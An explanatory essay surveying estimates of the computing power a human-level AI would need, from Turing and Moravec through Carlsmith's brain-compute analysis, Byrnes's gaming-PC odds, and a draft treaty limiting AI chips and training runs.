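# Whether existing hardware is enough to run human-level AI, and what the estimates assume

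## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A human-level AI is a computer system that can do the intellectual work of a capable adult. Many writers call much the same thing artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Such a system needs a program and a machine to run it on, and people have disagreed since the first electronic computers about which of the two is missing. Some claim that a computer now in use could run a human-level AI if it had the right program, though the AI might think far more slowly than a person does and the computer might have to use disk drives to make up for too little memory.

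The claim is about what a machine could do with a program that may not have been written yet, so past failures cannot easily refute it. Decades of work on weak computers show that nobody found such a program for them, not that none exists. Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law* distinguishes two routes to powerful AI. Emulating a whole human brain in software would take somewhere between 10¹⁸ and 10⁴³ operations per second, on the estimates Gwern cites. Designing an intelligence from scratch might take as much, or far less if there are efficient methods that evolution could not reach. A working emulation would therefore set an upper limit on the hardware required, but the minimum could be anywhere below that.

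### Versions of the claim

"Existing hardware" may mean a data centre with thousands of AI chips, a supercomputer, a gaming PC, or a home computer of the 1980s or 1990s. The claim is stronger for a smaller machine, because whatever runs on a gaming PC will also run in a data centre, but the reverse does not hold. Proving that a 1995 home computer is too small therefore does not show that a gaming PC is.

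How slowly the machine is allowed to run matters just as much. The slowdown factor is machine time divided by the time a human brain would take for the same thinking. At a factor of 5, an hour's thought takes five hours. At 1,000, it takes about six weeks, and three years of continuous running produce about 26 hours of thought. At a million, it takes 114 years, so the claim might still be true but would have no practical use.

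Running a finished system is different from training it, which means doing the computation that produces it. Training usually takes far more computation, so a PC could be powerful enough to run a human-level AI that only a data centre could train.

Finally, writers use "human-level" to mean different things. Some would accept a machine that can hold a five-minute conversation, while others want original science at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. An estimate means little unless its author specifies which tasks the machine must perform and how capable an adult it must match.

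### Why slowness is allowed and small storage is not

The allowance for slowness rests on the digital computer being a universal machine, as Turing (1950) described it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. With suitable programming, adequate storage and sufficient speed, it can imitate any other machine that steps between a finite number of definite states. A computer that is too slow still reaches the same answer later, but one that cannot hold the program and its data never does. Delay still counts as failure in a task with a deadline, such as driving a car.

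The Intel 286, a processor from 1982, has attracted objections of both kinds. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, relays one critic's point that processing live video takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame, which already exceeds the 286's clock speed. That objection doesn't apply if the AI is allowed to run slowly. Byrnes's own objection is mainly about memory. A 286 can address only 16 MB of working memory (RAM), and he suspects that the world is too complicated for 16 MB of knowledge to be enough. He also thinks the chip is too slow to compensate by working things out again whenever they are needed. But the 16 MB limit applies only to RAM. A hard drive would let the machine store much more, though the problem would then be speed again.

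Josh Cogliati (2023), in *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, reasons in the same way about the Commodore 64, a home computer with 64 KiB (65,536 bytes) of memory. A plain list of 10,000 English words takes up 75,880 bytes, so a fluent speaker's vocabulary will not fit without compression. Adding a cassette recorder that a person has to start by hand would not change his conclusion, but a disk drive that the computer controls might, because it serves as extra, slower memory. With this disk-backed memory, the computer keeps data on the drive and fetches it into RAM when the program needs it.

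How slowly a program runs depends on the machine's arithmetic speed, memory size and memory bandwidth. Engineers measure arithmetic speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, can do about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s by Byrnes's figure. Such ratings are best cases. A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the card reaches its rated speed only on dense matrix multiplication, where every number in a large grid takes part, while the brain's signalling is sparse. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) presents the view of Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on low-level chip software, that today's programs leave current chips vastly underused. If he is right, existing machines could do more than they do now.

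Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can travel from memory to the processor. The RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory and a bandwidth of about 1,000 GB per second, so it can read its entire memory roughly 40 times a second. The chip could do about 80 operations in the time one byte takes to arrive, so a program that does fewer than 80 per byte leaves the chip waiting for data. *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (John Hennessy, 2026) points out that running many tasks in parallel helps only partly. It hides latency, the delay before requested data arrives, because the processor can work on another task in the meantime, but it doesn't overcome a limit on bandwidth.

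All this fits in one line. Suppose a step of thought takes N operations and has to fetch B bytes, on a machine that performs F operations and moves W bytes per second. The step then takes at least

max(N/F, B/W) seconds.

Moving the data from graphics memory to a disk reduces W but does not change N, F or B. How much W falls depends on where in the storage hierarchy the data ends up.

| Level | What it is | Speed, size and cost |
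|---|---|---|
| Graphics memory | Memory mounted beside the graphics chip | The fastest level, and small: 24 GB at about 1,000 GB per second on an RTX 4090 |
| RAM | The computer's main working memory | Slower than graphics memory; usually easier to expand |
| Solid-state drive | Memory chips that keep their contents without power | Much slower than RAM; larger, and cheaper per byte |
| Hard drive | Spinning magnetic disks with a moving arm | The slowest level, and the cheapest per byte |

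Drives read data most efficiently in long, sequential stretches. A random read, which fetches a small piece from an arbitrary place, is far less efficient, especially on a hard drive, which has to move its arm first. So the order in which a program needs its data can matter as much as the amount.

### Who has made the claim

Turing made the claim first, and more cautiously than later writers. He measured storage in binary digits, or bits, and put the capacity of the computer then working at Manchester at about 165,000 bits (some 20 kilobytes). He wrote that estimates for the brain ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits (1.25 gigabytes to 125 terabytes). He inclined to the lower values and thought that only a very small fraction of this storage was used for the higher kinds of thinking, and most of the rest for visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits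 (125 megabytes) to play his imitation game, in which it tries to pass for a person in conversation, at least against a blind man. By his reckoning, that is half the content of the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

Turing did not see speed as an obstacle, because the parts of a 1950 computer that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. Storage would have to grow, since even 10⁷ bits was only a practicable possibility at the time, but he expected engineers to manage that. He called the problem "mainly one of programming". He estimated that about sixty people, each matching his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded none of their work.

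The RTX 4090 alone can store nearly 200 times Turing's 10⁹ bits. But he set a low bar, predicting only that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling machine from human after five minutes of questions. He gave no derivation for the storage figure and admitted he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

More than half a century later John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, went further. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that in his opinion the computers of thirty years earlier, about 1977, were fast enough to be intelligent, if only people had known how to program them. He offered no arithmetic, but he believed that whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to match a person, its programmers have failed to understand the mechanism that makes the task easy. He gave the example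 of chess programs, which played at grandmaster level by examining enormous numbers of positions, and he expected that better understanding would give the same strength with far less computation. This is a reason to think that computing requirements can fall, but not an estimate of how far, and they would have to fall a very long way for a 1977 computer to be enough.

Byrnes, who works on AI safety, put odds on a particular machine. He gave a 75 per cent chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023, with an RTX 4090, is enough for human-level AI at human speed, and 85 per cent that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 will manage at least a fifth of human speed. The conditions carry much of the weight:

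- The odds are for running the system. Training is a separate question.
- Human-level means able to do science as well as von Neumann, a far higher bar than Turing's.
- The date is about three years after it becomes widely known how to build such a system, so people have had time to make it efficient. He would shorten the period if the AIs themselves helped and lengthen it if the knowledge stayed secret.

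He reached the 75 per cent by comparing the card with what he thinks the brain computes and stores, so it is not a forecast that anyone will find the program. In June 2024 he raised his upper limit for the information the brain stores from about 10 GB to about 100 GB, which is more than the card's memory holds, but he kept the same odds. His first figure is for a program running at full human speed, so someone who accepts his reasoning should give the slow, disk-backed version an even higher probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, has suggested that even a home computer from 1995 might be enough.

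Cogliati came at the matter from the other end, asking which computers are too weak to be dangerous. His 2023 list runs as follows.

| Machine | Memory | Speed | Cogliati's verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 64 KiB | 25 thousand FLOP/s | Almost certainly safe on its own |
| Cray-1 (1970s supercomputer) | 8 MiB | 160 million FLOP/s | Probably safe from creating AGI by accident |
| Raspberry Pi 4B (cheap hobby computer) | 4 GiB | 13.5 billion FLOP/s | Unknown; thousands together probably dangerous |
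| IBM's Watson (2011) | 16 TiB | 80 trillion FLOP/s | Probably dangerous |
| Top-ten supercomputer | 1,000 TiB | 60 quadrillion FLOP/s | Almost certainly dangerous |

The fastest machine on the list is 2.4 trillion times as fast as the slowest, which reflects how uncertain he was. His verdicts also rest on different kinds of evidence. For the Commodore 64, he used the storage argument. For the top supercomputers, he relied on an estimate that about 20 quadrillion FLOP/s would be enough to emulate a brain. For the Cray-1, he observed that programmers have had that much computing power for decades without producing AGI, and that evolution has not produced general intelligence in a fruit fly's brain, which he thought had roughly comparable power. These observations offer some reassurance that nobody will create AGI on such a machine by accident, but they are weak evidence against the claim itself,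 which supposes a program that those programmers did not have.

His view then moved towards smaller machines. In February 2025 Cogliati (2025), in *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans or ?*, called 64 KiB of total storage, including disks, definitely too little for an AI that could gain independence from people, and 2 MiB very likely too little. Both amounts are below the Cray-1's 8 MiB, which he had called "probably safe" two years before. He also widened his range at the upper end, now taking brain emulation to need about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and a petabyte (a million gigabytes). In a later post, *Is it possible to prevent AGI?*, he judged that ordinary PCs can probably run AGI and that only home computers of about 1985 are surely too weak. Part of his evidence was that a PC with 4 GiB of RAM can run a language model, a program trained to predict text, that converses at least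 as well as a ten- or eleven-year-old. Conversing is close to what Turing's test requires but far from what Byrnes's does. By May 2026 he was citing Yudkowsky, Byrnes and himself to support the view that current high-end PCs, or something less, are probably enough.

### Hardware overhang and limits on chips

If these people are right, the world has a hardware overhang, meaning far more hardware than a newly found program needs, so that many copies could start at once. Byrnes reported that people had bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023. If one card can run one human-level AI at human speed, those cards alone could do the thinking of 130,000 people soon after the program became available. At a slowdown factor of 1,000, each copy would think at a thousandth of human speed, and the same cards would do the daily thinking of 130 people.

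Some people cite the overhang to argue that it is safer to invent human-level AI soon, before more chips accumulate. Byrnes gives this argument little weight because he estimates that enough chips already exist. He cares more about how a small hardware requirement would affect regulation, since governments can monitor a giant cluster much more easily than a PC in a bedroom. Even if the owners of giant clusters always have smarter AIs than hobbyists do, he argues, some harms, such as making and releasing a new pandemic, depend on an AI's absolute capability, and the big players may not use their advantage to protect anyone. He also does not accept that the first human-level AI must appear on one of the biggest clusters, because most experiments run on small ones, where a university group or a startup might find a much more efficient method.

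The most detailed proposal for limiting chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the United States and China to lead. Its training limits are totals of operations (FLOP), not speeds:

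- Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP is prohibited.
- Further training of existing models is prohibited above 10²³ FLOP.
- Any training above 10²² FLOP needs approval and monitoring.

The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or 15,840 trillion FLOP/s, in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the authors' calculation, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴, so cheating with an undeclared cluster of that size would be slow.

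These limits deliberately exclude gaming PCs. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the threshold equals about 50 to 160 ordinary PCs. The draft aims to stop people from making new and more capable systems, but it leaves them free to run most existing ones. If Byrnes is right about the gaming PC, the draft would not stop anyone from running a human-level AI once the program was in circulation. Scher and colleagues recognize this danger and cite a trend in which the computation needed to train a system of given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a 16-chip training run would need about a fifth of one H100, which is roughly the capacity of an ordinary PC. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, so their draft restricts research as well as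 chips. They concede that a new approach needing much less computation would defeat it.

In *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* (May 2026), Cogliati objects that limiting hardware could rule out ethical AGI while still allowing unethical AGI. He supposes that any AGI needs some minimum amount of hardware, and that an ethical one, which can reliably choose actions that do not harm other beings, has its own minimum. If the smallest ethical AGI lost the parts that work out whom its actions would affect, it would be smaller but still an AGI, so the ethical minimum is probably higher. If governments set a limit between the two minimums, any AGI that fits under it would be unethical. Regulators who lowered the limit into this gap as a precaution would therefore remove the only good outcomes. Cogliati allows that the gap might vanish if an intelligent system needs almost no extra hardware to be ethical.

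The first commenter did not see why the gap matters, because everyone dies either way if the hardware allowed is enough for a superintelligence. Cogliati agreed that this follows if a superintelligence built without knowing how to make it ethical is almost certain to be unethical. But he said that if there were a 10 per cent chance of surviving one, it would matter whether the limit is above or below the ethical minimum. The commenter replied that the chance is infinitesimal.

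Even with his 10 per cent, the objection leaves out the chance that someone builds an AGI at all. Cogliati's probabilities are for an AGI turning out unethical once someone has made it, and he accepts that more hardware makes it likelier that someone will. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a generous limit leaves a 50 per cent chance of an AGI, with nine in ten of them fatal, while a limit inside the gap leaves a 20 per cent chance, with all of them fatal. The stricter limit is still much safer, because it cuts the risk of a fatal AGI from 45 per cent to 20. The gap does harm only where tightening the limit barely reduces the chance that someone builds an AGI.

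Another exchange in the comments was about whether the minimums can change. If researchers learn to build ethical systems that need less hardware, the gap narrows, and a ban could give them time to do so. Cogliati answered that he meant physical constants, the least hardware that would suffice under any technology, and that it may be impossible to determine them.

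## Counting the operations per second

Most people who have estimated the computing speed a human-level AI would need have started from the human brain, the one machine known to do human-level intellectual work. Cogliati may still be right that nobody can determine the least hardware such an AI could run on.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, made the most thorough attempt at an estimate. A philosopher by training, he consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know how soon advanced AI might arrive. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any task that a human brain can do. His examples include taking no more than a week to review a *Nature* submission as well as the average reviewer would, and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition in six hours.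 He treats all human brains as roughly alike. They differ in size by a factor of about two, which is much smaller than the other uncertainties.

### What the brain can and cannot show

Carlsmith compares the brain to the only bridge that engineers planning a new brick bridge have ever seen. If it contains 100,000 bricks, the engineers know that 100,000 are enough, but not how few a better design would use. Like a working emulation, the brain can only set an upper limit on the computing power that human-level AI requires.

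For some tasks, the minimum is clearly far lower than the brain's figure. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advised Carlsmith's project, has pointed out that a program can play chess far better than a human with much less computing power than an insect's brain has. Byrnes gives rough numbers in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. A neural network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play at that level, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thinks science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but he said in 2018 that it wasn't clear how much better. He also expects that the brain does at least some tasks about as efficiently as anything could, using most of its resources, so its figure would be close to the minimum for those tasks.

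Neurons don't perform floating-point arithmetic, so any claim that a certain number of operations per second is "enough" depends on a judgment about how many operations would do the work of each component of the brain. If the estimate leaves out a process that the brain relies on, the result will be too low.

### From the retina to the whole brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec published an estimate in 1988 that avoids the question of how neurons compute. He took a part of the nervous system whose job a computer could already do, worked out what the job cost the computer, and scaled up. The part he chose was the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, which sends its results to the brain along about a million fibres. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports on edges and movement in one small patch of the scene. He knew from his work on robot vision that detecting an edge or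 a movement took about 100 calculations. He allowed ten detections a second, roughly the rate at which people stop being able to tell separate images apart. So the retina needs

10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second.

By Moravec's figures the brain is roughly 100,000 times as heavy as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain.

Both steps are open to dispute. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to changes in light and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on brain emulation, objected to scaling by volume because the two tissues are too different, and preferred to count neurons. That would cut the answer to between 10¹² and 10¹³. Counting synapses instead would raise it to as much as 10¹⁵.

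More recent work on the retina gives much higher estimates. Two research groups have trained neural networks to predict the signals that individual retinal cells send when the eye sees natural images. Carlsmith calculates that these networks need 10⁷ to 10⁸ FLOP/s for each output cell, compared with Moravec's 1,000, and that scaling them up to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. He treats this as weak evidence because the networks reproduce the exact timing of a cell's signals, which may be more than the retina's job requires, and because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large.

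He calls this approach the functional method, and he also applies it to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes see. An efficient image classifier, a program that names the main object in a picture, needs about 10⁹ operations per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images a second. To scale this up to the whole brain, he has to guess what share of the brain's capacity does the same job (between 0.003 and 1 per cent) and how much bigger the classifier would have to be to match human vision (10 to 1,000 times). He admits that he largely made these inputs up, and he isn't sure the first means anything, since he thinks it resembles asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The resulting estimates run from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

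The same weakness affects estimates that start from other skills. The technologist Eric Drexler got 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain from a speech-recognition program and 10¹³ from a translation program, by assuming that the brain devotes at least 0.1 per cent of its capacity to recognising speech and 1 per cent to translating. Byrnes makes a similar comparison with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. He supposes that one pass forward and back through the model, about 3 × 10¹¹ operations, is vaguely like thinking a thought, that a thought takes 0.3 seconds, and that a tenth of a 10¹⁴ FLOP/s cortex works on it. The brain would then use 3 × 10¹² operations per thought, ten times as many as GPT-3. The comparison shows that 10¹⁴ is not absurdly low, but only if a pass through GPT-3 achieves as much as a human thought.

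### Synapses, spikes and operations

Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which counts the signals that pass between neurons and assigns each a number of arithmetic operations. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At each synapse, the spike raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. If the combined changes raise the voltage enough, that neuron fires too.

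| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second, in total | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP for each spike through a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Result | 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |

The synapse count comes from about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The firing rate is lower than many earlier writers assumed. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used about that figure for the whole brain. But in 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that the brain's energy supply limits neurons in the cortex to an average of about 0.16 spikes per second, and that a rate of 1.8 would use more energy than the entire brain normally consumes. Electrodes also tend to pick up the most active cells, so direct recordings may overstate the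 average. Carlsmith thinks a rate of 10 is possible but unlikely, and it would raise the top of his range to 10¹⁸.

In the simplest model of a synapse, each spike takes one operation, which adds the synapse's strength to the voltage of the receiving neuron. The numbers need not be precise, since most estimates put the precision of a synapse's strength at a few bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. His high figure of 100 operations per spike allows for complications. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who designs brain-inspired circuits, assigns 40 operations to modeling how the current through a synapse rises and fades after a spike, and at least ten more to learning. Carlsmith rounds up to allow for anything else he has missed.

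This sum leaves out the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. Synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, but a simulation may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second, whereas a synapse receives at most one spike a second. These two differences roughly cancel, so the number of operations the firing computation adds depends on how detailed the neuron model must be.

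| Model of one neuron | Arithmetic | For 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, as in artificial neural networks | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ FLOP/s |
| Simplified spiking neuron | 13 FLOP every millisecond | about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane | 120 FLOP every 0.1 milliseconds | about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Deep neural network trained to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron | 10 million FLOP every millisecond | about 10²¹ FLOP/s |

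Carlsmith considers the Hodgkin–Huxley model more detailed than necessary and takes it as his upper limit, which leaves the range at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He doesn't think learning pushes the total outside this range, because many of the changes involved are slow and the standard way of training an artificial network only about doubles the arithmetic per pass. He also expects the brain's other signals, such as hormone-like molecules that drift between cells, to add little, because most are slower than spikes or reach whole groups of cells at once. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may process some information, but by one estimate each uses only about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron.

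### Energy and communication

Physics sets an upper limit on how many operations per second the brain's energy supply can power. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. An ordinary 8-bit operation erases at least eight bits, because it takes in two numbers and outputs only one. A computer running on the same power could therefore do at most about 10²¹ such operations per second.

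Carlsmith has to assume that the brain erases at least one bit for every step that a FLOP would replace in order to turn this into a limit on what matching the brain requires. That isn't necessarily true, because a computer can in principle work while erasing almost nothing. Several of the experts he consulted still thought the limit was safe because the brain's parts waste so much energy. A single spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. Carlsmith finds this inefficiency a more convincing reason to accept the limit than Landauer's principle itself.

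His fourth method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Christiano estimated that the brain passes about 10¹¹ bytes per second between nearby neurons. Nvidia's V100, an AI chip that sold for about $10,000 in 2020, moves 10¹² bytes per second to and from its memory and performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If the brain has a similar ratio of communication to calculation, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s should be more than enough to match it. But the research group AI Impacts got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with similar reasoning, using a supercomputer benchmark that measures how fast a machine can follow links through a large network. And when Carlsmith compares memory instead of communication, the brain appears equivalent to 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. He puts little weight on any of these figures.

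Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent. These are one person's judgements about an unsettled science, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

### Byrnes's lower figure and the discount for not simulating cells

Byrnes starts from the mechanistic estimate and lowers each factor. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better guess than 10¹⁵, because the higher number seems to come from an unexplained figure in a talk and from assuming that every neuron has as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. He also prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1. Together these figures give 10¹³ spikes through synapses per second, but to be cautious he uses a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. He then counts one operation per spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

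Next he divides by "maybe a factor of 100", reasoning that engineers who understood how the brain learns and thinks could program the same method directly, without imitating the cells that carry it out. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few steps, or it can simulate a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, as the chip multiplies them. Both give the same answer, but the simulation is slower by orders of magnitude.

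His other example is the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. An emulator is a program that makes a PC behave like the console. One programmer set out to write a perfectly faithful emulator and struggled to get it to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. Yet in the 1990s people played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, using emulators that took shortcuts and needed patches for some games. Perfect fidelity thus took about 120 times the clock speed. Simulating every transistor is slower still, and in 2011 the fastest PCs could not run *Pong*, a game from 1972, in real time that way.

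Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion from the V100 chip. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at 10⁹ clock cycles a second, so counting one operation per transistor per cycle would give 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what it can do. There is also some biological evidence that fewer operations may be enough. In local networks of thousands of neurons, activity seems to vary along only about ten independent dimensions, which suggests that many neurons carry the same information and that a program could treat them as a group. Carlsmith therefore finds it plausible that less than 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough.

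How much of this applies to the brain depends on what a synapse is like. If it resembles a transistor, a small part that means little on its own, the discount could be enormous. If it is more like a parameter in an artificial neural network, there may be little to discount, because running such a network already takes only about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter it uses. The figure of one operation per spike treats the synapse like a parameter and leaves out nearly all of the cell's chemistry, so the number Byrnes divides may already include some of the saving he expects.

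The console analogy is also incomplete, because people who write an emulator can look at the screen to see which details they can drop, while neuroscientists don't know what most of the brain's circuits are for. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter everything, and still could not meaningfully explain how it processes information. Good engineers could probably greatly reduce the computation needed by programming the brain's method directly, but only after someone discovers that method.

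Byrnes acknowledges that he doesn't justify the factor of 100. He supports his figure of one operation per spike with a paper that interprets some of the activity in a cortical neuron's branches as simple logic, though he suspects the branches also do other things. He also expects savings because some of the brain's processing is for smell and because evolution has had little time to adapt the brain for science, but he doesn't calculate the second saving.

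His headline figure doesn't depend on most of this. His sum came to at most 10¹⁴ before he applied the discount and at most 10¹² afterwards. He calls 10¹⁴ "a very conservative upper bound" because he leaves that hundredfold saving as a margin. If a spike takes 100 operations, the top of Carlsmith's range, the discount exactly offsets the increase. The margin is too small if single neurons are as complex as the most computationally demanding models imply, or if engineers never discover the brain's method. Byrnes worries most about the second possibility, that researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation and make up for it with brute force.

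### The case for higher numbers

The strongest evidence for a much larger figure concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed a network seven layers deep, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to run. Running one for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. When they removed one type of receptor from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the complexity came from that receptor.

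Carlsmith takes the result seriously but doesn't adopt the number. The researchers thought a smaller network might be enough, and they were aiming for much more exact predictions than the brain may need. Predicting a system can also take more computation than the system itself can be used to perform. For example, it takes a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but a hurricane can't be used as a supercomputer. Beniaguev's group proposed a test that would avoid this problem, which is to teach a single living neuron a task that such a network can do, like recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure, but Christiano is very sceptical that a neuron could learn the task.

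The simple sum could also be too low because it counts no operations for a synapse between spikes. If something important happens during that time, a program would have to update every synapse at every time step. One operation per synapse every millisecond comes to 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Some circuits work on an even finer timescale. Neurons in an owl's hearing system, for example, distinguish sounds less than ten microseconds apart. Kording has suggested that the brain may learn by adjusting its ion channels, the gates that let charged particles into a cell. The brain has far more ion channels than synapses.

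Carlsmith argues that the many ways the estimate could be too low are not independent, since a brain that does elaborate computation in its synapses probably does so in its dendrites as well. So having many of them does less to make it likely that at least one is real. Several also have counterparts that would make the estimate too high.

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out how the cost of emulating a brain rises with the level of detail.

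| What the emulation represents | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| The cell's chemistry (its metabolism) | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The last four rows span the range that Gwern cites for brain emulation. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on emulation, participants put the necessary detail somewhere between spikes and metabolism, which would require 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. But most of them were already interested in copying brains, and copying a brain is a stricter goal than matching its abilities. Carlsmith also thinks the figures were very rough. The figure for spikes seems too low, since the method used elsewhere in the same list would make it about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

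Forecasters have also given high estimates. Byrnes reports that in early 2023, the median forecast of 108 people on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was that human-level AI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after it first appears. He thinks this is at least 3,000 times too high. Only one forecaster, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, had given a specific argument for such numbers. Aguirre would be surprised if evolution had not brought the brain within a couple of orders of magnitude of Landauer's limit. Byrnes replies that a nerve fibre uses energy along its whole length just to carry a signal, without computing anything.

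He suspects that many of the others were imagining a scaled-up version of existing language models. That might be a fair forecast of what the first such systems will use, especially as the Metaculus question sets a lower bar than von Neumann. But the claim about existing hardware is about what a well-designed program would need.

### What the range means for actual machines

Dividing the required FLOP/s by a machine's peak rating gives the slowdown factor if arithmetic speed is the only limit. A factor below 1 means the machine would run the AI faster than a person thinks.

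| Machine and peak rating | If 10¹³ is enough | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ | 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4B (1.35 × 10¹⁰) | 740 | 74,000 | 7.4 million | 74 billion |
| RTX 4090 (8.3 × 10¹³) | 0.12 | 12 | 1,200 | 12 million |
| One H100 (9.9 × 10¹⁴) | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 1 million |
| 16 H100s (1.6 × 10¹⁶) | under 0.01 | 0.06 | 6 | 63,000 |
| 100,000 H100s (9.9 × 10¹⁹) | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 10 |

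At the speed Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, a gaming PC with an RTX 4090 would take twelve hours to do an hour's worth of human thinking. At the top of his mechanistic range, it would take seven weeks. At 10²¹ operations per second, it would take nearly 1,400 years, and only a large data centre could run the program at a useful speed. A gaming card may do somewhat better than the table shows, because chips do low-precision arithmetic faster and 8-bit numbers may be precise enough.

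AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) estimates when a computer that matches the brain's operations per second will cost no more than a human does. It assumes a human costs $100 an hour, which over three years of continuous running would pay for $2.6 million of hardware. AI Impacts puts the brain at 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so a competitive machine has to deliver between 4 × 10⁹ and 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per dollar. Cheap hardware in 2017 delivered between 3 × 10⁸ and 3 × 10¹⁰. Allowing for falling prices, hardware could become competitive anywhere from 14 years before 2017 to 41 years after it. AI Impacts gave a 30 per cent chance that such hardware already existed, 45 per cent that it would arrive by 2040 and 25 per cent that it would come later, and did not change those odds when it last updated the page in 2020.

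The odds should be higher now. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a dollar buys around 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which is well above the bottom of AI Impacts' range and about a quarter of the top. The result also depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, the requirement falls to about 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s per dollar, which nearly all of the 2017 hardware in the comparison met.

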